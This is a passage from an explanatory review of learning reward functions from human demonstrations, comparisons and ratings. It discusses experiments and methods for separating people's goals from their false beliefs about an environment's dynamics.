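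The result depends on several decisions about which data to use. The researchers recruited 259 people and kept the 146 who passed two attention checks. Passing required strongly preferring the clip with good driving and reporting extreme confidence, so an attentive person who reported less confidence could fail. The researchers then removed eight people at random to leave 46 in each group, although their statistical test does not require equal groups. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence.

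The last decision, to drop low-confidence answers, is the most questionable because the videos could have affected how confident people felt, and therefore which answers counted. Suppose both videos left people's preferences unchanged, but the crashes made people less sure about the fast clips they preferred. The remaining answers from that group would then look more cautious. The researchers defend the filter by saying that low-confidence answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. They also point out that they used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. An analysis of all the answers would show how much the filter affects the results.

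The crash video could also have made participants care more about safety in general, which would change their goals, not their beliefs. Their written comments suggest that the video changed their beliefs about the car, but the researchers did not test whether the people with the lowest opinion of the car were the most cautious.

If we accept the result, it counts against pure return-based judgement. Nothing went wrong in any of the clips, so the earlier video should not have influenced a person who judged only what happened. In the overtaking pair, the car that overtakes ends the clip safely back in its lane and further along the road, so its prospects should be no worse than those of the car that waits. A person who still prefers the car that waits is probably judging the decision to overtake. That would be closer to advantage-based judgement, under which a false belief distorts comparisons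 as badly as it distorts demonstrations. However, the researchers analysed averages over many pairs, so their results do not show whether the effect appeared in this one.

The instructions may have encouraged people to judge this way. The researchers told participants that their answers would help to improve the car, and chose the wording so that people would think about how a learning car might behave. Also, the beliefs in question were about the car's competence, not the road. The two kinds of belief enter the choice models in much the same way, but people may treat them differently.

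### How people judge clips

Knox and colleagues tested the judgement models more directly, on people who had correct beliefs. They taught participants a game in which a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some squares contain coins or roadblocks. Participants practised on several maps, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who scored poorly on questions about the game or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

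The advantage-based model predicted these answers slightly better than the return-based model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The advantage-based model's average loss, $-\log P$ for the answer that the person gave, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the return-based model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual answer.

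A second test gave clearer evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Among pairs of clips whose returns differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, as measured by the change in the value of its position from start to end. The rank correlation was about 0.3. People may not have calculated this change, since someone who just liked to see the van get closer to its destination would often give the same answers.

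If people judge the van's prospects, false beliefs about the dynamics could affect their comparisons. Knox and colleagues did not test this, because they made sure that participants understood the game.

Their data also can't show whether people judge decisions or only prospects, because the two differ mainly in how people treat luck, and nothing in this game happens by chance. The data therefore leave open whether a learner could separate people's goals from their false beliefs, as it can when their judgements follow the bootstrapped return.

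The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers. With samples of about 18 to 90 answers, the advantage-based learner found a nearly optimal policy more often than the return-based one. With about 180 or more, both always found one. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the return-based learner's performance, because without that batch it did worse than a van that moved at random.

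### Changing how people judge

If people don't naturally judge by return, a designer could try to teach them to. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to make people's preferences fit a chosen preference model, mostly using the same delivery game. They tried showing the relevant score next to each clip, training people to work it out themselves, and changing only the wording of the question.

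The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model ranks higher. In each cell, the first figure is for a control group and the second is for a group that the researchers tried to move towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Return-based target | Advantage-based target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on display | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
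| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people agreed more with the advantage-based model than with the return-based one, as in the earlier study. But the results for the return-based target show that people can change how they judge.

Displaying the score worked for both models, although nobody told participants to use it. This method is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate the score would already know the reward function.

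Training does not have this limitation. People in the return-based group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12. The researchers also told them not to choose a path because it looked likely to earn more later. During the experiment, the question was "which path has the highest score so far?", so the effect comes from the training and the new question together.

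The return-based training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The advantage-based training did not, perhaps because the control group already agreed with that model 73% of the time. The researchers also suspect fatigue, since people with this training found it harder to stay focused. However, people were less convinced by the return-based rule, and some evidently followed it without fully accepting it. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, people in the original game rated the return-based rule 4.2 on average and the advantage-based rule 6.3.

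Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with the return-based model by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference, possibly because people were already judging decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the wording of the question in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to another tunnel at random. They asked one group which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping that people would consider the rewards in the clip and the van's prospects at its end, but not whether the decision had been wise. This is roughly bootstrapped-return judgement. The question did not significantly increase agreement with that model, but it did move people significantly towards advantage-based judgement.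 The effect of a question is therefore hard to predict, at least in games with chance events.

The training and question experiments were small, and the researchers excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention: 19 of 49 in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in both the return-based and control groups, but only 1 of 11 in the advantage-based group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The main statistical tests also assume that answers are independent, although each group's answers came from only nine or ten people, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

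Getting people to judge by return did not always produce a better reward function. In the original game, a return-based learner did worse with answers from people given return-based training than with the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a return-based model cannot detect a constant added to every step's reward when clips have equal length. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip in which the van finished early, which could reveal the constant. The control group's habit of looking ahead may have made up for this, since a learner that mistakes advantages for rewards can still find the best policy. Return-based training might therefore need clips of different lengths or complete trajectories.

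Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all their participants the correct rules of the game, so they did not test whether return-based training protects comparisons from false beliefs. Partial success may not be enough. Suppose that many people who wrongly believe the ledge is slippery compare finished recordings of the two routes, and that three quarters of their answers follow return-based judgement and one quarter advantage-based judgement. They then prefer the short route

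$$0.75 \times 0.982 + 0.25 \times 0.119 \approx 0.77$$

of the time. A return-based learner infers a step penalty of about 0.30, when the true value is 1. This is better than the estimate of −0.5 from demonstrations, and it has the right sign, but a quarter of the answers has caused 70% of the penalty to disappear. The damage is so large because the learner expects almost everyone to prefer the short route, and even a modest number of contrary answers suggests that the routes are close in value.

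### Both kinds of feedback from the same people

Ghosal and colleagues collected both demonstrations and comparisons from seven people, aged 21 to 58. Participants moved a circle around a grid of coloured tiles and could see how much each colour was worth. They received 250 points for reaching the goal. They gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

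The researchers deliberately made demonstrating harder. The circle moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key. A demonstration lasted at most 25 steps, or about four seconds. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw the complete paths of two trajectories and the number of steps each spent on every colour.

The main purpose was to test whether estimating $\beta$ for each type of feedback helps. The learner estimated $\beta$ from a participant's answers for four reward functions and then inferred the fifth. Compared with a default $\beta$ of 1, this improved results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between the two types (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

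As far as anyone knows, the participants did not have a false belief about the sliding. The researchers explained it in the instructions and let people practise for as long as they liked. The poor demonstrations are more likely to come from slow reactions than from wrong predictions, so this result is weak evidence about how false beliefs affect demonstrations and comparisons. Some participants may still have misjudged how far the circle would slide, but the researchers did not measure what they believed.

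Estimating $\beta$ helped, which also suggests that the errors were mostly random. In the same researchers' simulations, estimating $\beta$ made little difference for demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about the dynamics. This is only weak evidence, because estimating $\beta$ did help with some other systematic biases and there were only seven participants.

The comparisons were also unusually easy. Participants could calculate each trajectory's return by multiplying the number of steps on each colour by that colour's value and adding the results. This is close to displaying the score, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found effective in getting people to judge by return. Few designers could offer the same help, because they are normally trying to learn the person's reward function. Participants also gave all 25 demonstrations before their 25 comparisons, so they had more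 experience of the task when they made the comparisons. The reported tests compare two ways of setting $\beta$ within each method of learning, but do not examine whether comparisons gave better results than demonstrations.

The study does show that people can accurately compare finished trajectories in a task they find hard to demonstrate. To test false beliefs this way, the researchers would have to give participants enough time to control the circle and mislead half of them about the dynamics. Shaheen and colleagues' instructions would work well for this. Researchers could tell some participants that stable ground is slippery and tell others the truth, then ask each person for either demonstrations or comparisons of finished walks.

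Suppose the false instruction moves demonstrations by one standard deviation, about as much as the instructions moved feedback on plans, and does not affect comparisons. A trial with roughly 50 people in each of the four groups would detect the difference between the two effects more than 90% of the time. If people partly judge decisions, so that comparisons move half as far as demonstrations, the same trial would detect the difference only about half the time. To detect this smaller difference reliably, a trial would need several times as many people or both types of feedback from each person.

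## Inferring the person's beliefs along with the reward

Comparisons of finished recordings protect a learner from people's false beliefs only if people judge the recordings by return, and the experiments suggest that many don't. A designer can instead use whatever feedback is available and try to infer what the person believes.

Suppose the person in the two-route example believes that the chance of slipping is $p$. They then value the long route at $20p - 4\theta$ more than the short one. If they take the long route 88% of the time at $\beta = 1$, the gap is 2, so

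$$\theta = 5p - 0.5.$$

A learner that assumes $p = 0.3$ infers the true step penalty of 1. If it instead assumes the person knows the ledge is safe, so that $p = 0$, it infers a penalty of −0.5, and if it assumes $p = 0.5$, it infers 2. The demonstrations fit all of these pairs of belief and penalty equally well, so the learner needs other evidence about $p$.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

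*Where Do You Think You're Going?* gets this evidence from tasks whose goals the researchers already know. Suppose they tell the person that each step loses one point and a fall loses ten. If the person still takes the long route 88% of the time, then $20p - 4 = 2$ and $p = 0.3$. The learner can use that value in later tasks where the step penalty is unknown.

One known task is not enough if $\beta$ is also unknown, because $p = 0.3$ with $\beta = 1$ predicts the same choices as $p = 0.4$ with $\beta = 0.5$. A second task in which a fall carries no penalty would distinguish the two. In that task, someone with the first pair of values would take the short route 73% of the time, and someone with the second only half the time.

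In larger tasks, the learner has to infer a whole set of believed dynamics. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Record the person's actions in several tasks with known reward functions $r_i$.
2. Fit a separate table or network of action values $Q_i$ for each task, together with one set of believed dynamics that all the tasks share.
3. Replace the true dynamics with the believed dynamics in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and infer the reward function of a new task.

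The second step minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \Big(Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a)\big[r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]\Big)^2.$$

The first term is small if the values explain the recorded actions. The second, weighted by $\rho$, is small if the values follow from the known rewards and the believed dynamics. With only one task, the algorithm can infer an absurd belief, such as that every action leads to the best possible next state. Such beliefs are harder to reconcile with actions from several tasks with different goals.

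In one simulation, a person on a seven-by-seven grid had the direction buttons mixed up. The algorithm learned the mix-up more accurately as the number of known tasks increased, and more easily if the mix-up was the same in every square. In another simulation, the person thought that the arrow keys set an object's velocity, when they really set its acceleration. The algorithm correctly inferred that the person believed the object had no inertia.

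The researchers also tested reward inference on the grid. A standard learner failed to learn the simulated person's reward function when it used the true dynamics, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. The test was favourable because the learner had 1,000 demonstrations per known task and the simulated person acted as the learner assumed.

The study with real people used the learned beliefs to assist players, not to infer rewards. Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, and the algorithm learned from five attempts per site. Their play fitted a slower version of the game with weaker forces. With assistance, they landed successfully far more often. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out also rose, from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

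These results do not show that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might play similarly, and the researchers acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model even if they know the real one. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help any novice. A comparison with an assistant that only slowed the craft would have shown whether the inferred beliefs mattered.

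### Learning beliefs and goals at the same time

Known goals are not always available. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to infer the reward function, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics together from demonstrations. Apart from the starting state, the probability of a demonstration is

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, r, P_{\text{believed}})\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

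The person's goals and beliefs determine their actions, while the true dynamics determine what happens next. In principle, a learner can therefore estimate the true dynamics from the outcomes and look for false beliefs in the person's actions.

The experiments did not test this, because the researchers assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics. Under that assumption, the demonstrator's choices give the learner extra information about the environment. In the simulated landscape, moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. If a traveller with a known destination keeps avoiding a shortcut through the forest, the learner can infer that moves there often fail, even if it never sees anyone try. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested to estimate the dynamics well. However, if the demonstrator avoided the forest because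 of a false belief about it, the learner would acquire the same false belief.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* tested a version of this joint method on the person with the mixed-up buttons. The method did better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs from known goals. The researchers say their own algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

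Joint inference can work if the person acts in several environments. Suppose the long route sometimes takes ten steps instead of six. The person then prefers the short route by 2 points, so $20p - 8\theta = -2$. Together with $20p - 4\theta = 2$, this gives $\theta = 1$ and $p = 0.3$. The learner must know $\beta$ and be right that the person is wrong only about the ledge. If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can infer only the ratio of $\theta$ to $p$ from these choices, however many route lengths the person tries.

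### Ratings that depend on beliefs

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer beliefs and goals from ratings of a robot's behaviour. Their method, GeReL, assumes that people work out what they would expect the robot to do and give high ratings to behaviour that matches. For a trajectory of $n$ steps, the predicted rating is

$$\text{rating} = \text{rating}_{\max} \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n},$$

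where $\tilde\pi$ is the Boltzmann policy for the person's reward function and believed dynamics.

In the two-route example, the person expects the walker to take the long route with probability 0.88. If the only real choice is at the start, every later step has probability 1. On a scale up to 10, the formula predicts a rating of $10 \times 0.88^{1/6} = 9.8$ for the long route and $10 \times 0.12^{1/2} = 3.5$ for the short one. With correct beliefs, the same person would rate them 5.1 and 9.9. The formula also lowers the rating less for a bad decision if many good steps follow it.

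GeReL's model of ratings is close to advantage-based judgement. The log of a Boltzmann probability measures how far an action's value falls below a smoothed maximum over the available actions, and the log of the rating averages this shortfall over the trajectory. False beliefs therefore affect ratings of finished recordings as well as plans.

GeReL starts with a prior over the reward weights and over what the person believes each action does. It repeatedly samples possible rewards and beliefs, computes the ratings they predict, and shifts its estimates towards those whose predictions match the person's ratings.

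In the simulation, a robot moved around a seven-by-seven grid with an attractive corner and an unpleasant one. The simulated person wrongly believed either that "up" and "down" were reversed or that all four directions were rotated. The researchers compared GeReL with a version that assumed correct beliefs, a standard method that learned from demonstrations, and a joint method adapted from Herman and colleagues. The table shows the distance between the learned and true values, so lower is better.

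| Method | Reward error, reversed | Belief error, reversed | Reward error, rotated | Belief error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Adapted joint method | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

Both methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of the true reward function when "up" and "down" were reversed. GeReL found the right pattern of rewards, though its error was still almost half as large as when it ignored the bias.

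GeReL can separate the belief from the goal here because the person's expectations vary across the grid. Someone who wants to reach the top right corner but has "up" and "down" reversed will expect the robot to press "down" in most rows. So will a well-informed person who wants the bottom right corner. But in the top row, the first person has reason to expect only "right", while the second still expects "down" some of the time.

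However, the simulated person is not very realistic. The formula scores the button the robot presses, even though the recording shows where the robot goes. A real person who wants the robot to go up would probably be pleased to see it go up, whatever they think the buttons do.

### The coffee robot

Gong and Zhang also tested GeReL with people. A robot had to fetch a cup of coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a mobile robot of a different shape. The researchers specified that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They recruited 20 people per group and kept 12 after excluding those who failed a check or finished in under three minutes.

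Before seeing the robot act, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The humanoid group thought a spill with the umbrella was more likely than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047), contrary to what the researchers had specified. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). Participants then rated seven demonstrations.

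GeReL inferred from the ratings that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about the robot getting wet, in line with the questionnaire. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that the humanoid group cared less about the robot getting wet. A plausible explanation is that people marked down the humanoid for using an umbrella because they expected a spill. A learner that assumes they know a spill is unlikely would take the low ratings to mean that they don't mind the robot getting wet.

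The evidence for this reversal is thin. The groups were small, and the differences between their answers were barely significant. The researchers checked only whether GeReL put the two groups in the right order on each question, and guessing would get both orders right a quarter of the time. The study therefore shows that ignoring beliefs can reverse a conclusion about real people, but it doesn't show how accurately GeReL estimates what an individual wants.

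### Inferring beliefs from comparisons

*What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022), a later doctoral thesis, applies the same approach to comparisons. It scores a trajectory by its return plus the logarithm of the probability that the person assigns to its transitions. Under this model, when two trajectories have the same return, people prefer the one that is less surprising to them.

Under this rule, the person in the two-route example scores the safe crossing at $8 + \log 0.7 = 7.6$ and the long route at 4. A return-based learner would infer a step penalty of 0.91, close to the true value of 1. The false belief would make the person prefer the long route only if they put the chance of a safe crossing below about 2%. The rule therefore predicts much less distortion than advantage-based judgement does, but the thesis tested it only on simulated people.

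In one of these tests, a robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor or a sandy one. The robot could handle ice but might get stuck in sand, and the simulated person believed the reverse. A standard comparison-based method learned to send the robot through the sand. After 800 comparisons, a robot trained with Gong's method did as well as one trained on the true reward function. In Lunar Lander with a wind that the person did not know about, neither method did as well as training on the true reward function.

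The method also learned beliefs and rewards more accurately when its prior was centred on an estimate of the true dynamics than when the prior was random. Centring the prior this way is sensible for someone with a few misconceptions, but it could make the method less accurate if the person is badly wrong about the dynamics.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods assume a particular rule for how goals and beliefs produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $r$ and a "planner", a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and mistakes.

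For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The commuter who takes the street every evening could dislike walking and fear the tiles. The same behaviour also fits someone who has no preferences and acts from habit, or someone who loves the courtyard and always does the opposite of what they want. Watching the commuter in more places does not help, since each explanation can be extended to cover whatever they do there.

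Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual way of dealing with this kind of problem, preferring simpler explanations, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy. The explanation from habit adds almost nothing to that minimum, whereas a realistic account of the commuter's fears and goals adds a lot.

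It also takes only a few extra instructions to reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses it back. A realistic explanation of someone's behaviour therefore always has an alternative that is about as simple but in which the person has exactly the opposite goals. This argument seems convincing for ordinary programming languages, but it is partly informal because program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

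They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which explanations of a person's behavior are reasonable, and that it cannot get these from observation alone.

Gong and Zhang reply that the result applies only if the learner doesn't know how a person computes decisions. A learner that knows the rule people use to turn rewards and beliefs into ratings can't change that rule to make every reward function fit the ratings. They admit that some ambiguity remains.

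The reply is correct, but most of the objection still holds. GeReL's rating formula is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs, and the ratings cannot fully test it, because a person with different goals who follows a different rule could give the same ratings. Even if the rating rule is known, the ratings may not determine the person's goals, as the formula $\theta = 5p - 0.5$ shows.

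Someone's goal can remain unclear even when their planner is fully known. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) posits that a person's behaviour and planner together reveal their reward function. Anna and Ben are a counterexample, because they had opposite goals but held the same belief about the ledge and behaved identically.

Known goals help with the objection because they let the learner see what the planner does with particular reward functions. The learner still has to assume that the person's beliefs and decision rule stay the same when the goal changes. It can partly test this assumption by learning the beliefs from all but one of the known tasks and checking whether they predict the person's behaviour in the remaining one.

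### Evidence that separates beliefs from goals

Demonstrations and comparisons together can reveal both the reward and the person's belief. In the two-route example, demonstrations show that $20p - 4\theta = 2$. If the person judges finished recordings by return, their comparisons show that $4\theta = 4$, so the learner finds $\theta = 1$ and then $p = 0.3$. The learner could then use the inferred belief to interpret demonstrations in places where it has no comparisons. But if the person judges by advantage, the comparisons add nothing to what the demonstrations showed.

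Another option is to ask people which of two recordings is more realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such questions to correct a machine's model of its environment. It replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the trajectory's log probability under the model. A person might say a robot performed better in a recording where it reached its goal by passing through a wall, but would not call that recording more realistic.

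The researchers assume that people's sense of physics is broadly right, but the same questions could reveal where it is wrong. Suppose a person compares a recording of a safe crossing with one of a fall from the ledge. If they call the safe crossing more realistic 70% of the time, the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives $p = 0.3$ without any assumption about their goals. But someone who always picks the more likely outcome would give the same answer for any $p$ below 0.5. The learner would then need to ask for the probability itself, or for a comparison with an event of known probability.

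Learning a whole model this way takes many comparisons. In simple simulated environments with error-free answers, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Correcting an existing model took far fewer. Getting 1,600 answers about the transitions the model was least sure of raised its accuracy on ten-by-ten mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. Finding out what a person believes about one thing, such as the chance of slipping on a particular ledge, should take fewer still.

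Designers can also ask people what they believe, as Gong and Zhang did. A rough answer may be enough to avoid the worst errors. In the two-route example, designers only need to know that $p$ is above 0.1 to conclude that the person dislikes extra steps. They need a more precise answer to estimate the size of the penalty, because an error of 0.05 in $p$ changes the estimate by 0.25. People may also be unable to describe the beliefs that guide quick physical actions, such as steering a lander.

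If the learner knows which belief is wrong, the obvious remedy is to tell the person or show them what really happens. Gong and Zhang suggest telling people but did not test this. They limited the number of demonstrations to keep participants from learning about the robot as they watched, which suggests they expected watching them to change beliefs.

The number of recordings needed depends on how firm the belief is. Suppose the person is as confident that $p = 0.3$ as someone who has seen three slips in ten crossings. If they give a recorded crossing the same weight as one they saw themselves, ten safe crossings reduce $p$ to 0.15 and fifty reduce it to 0.05. A learner that assumed correct beliefs would infer step penalties of 0.25 and 0.75 from their demonstrations, instead of −0.5.

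The recordings would have to be representative, because showing only safe crossings of a ledge that is sometimes slippery would give the person a new false belief. The learner would also need to track when each demonstration took place. The methods above assume that a person's beliefs stay the same, so they would misinterpret a mix of demonstrations from before and after the person saw the recordings.
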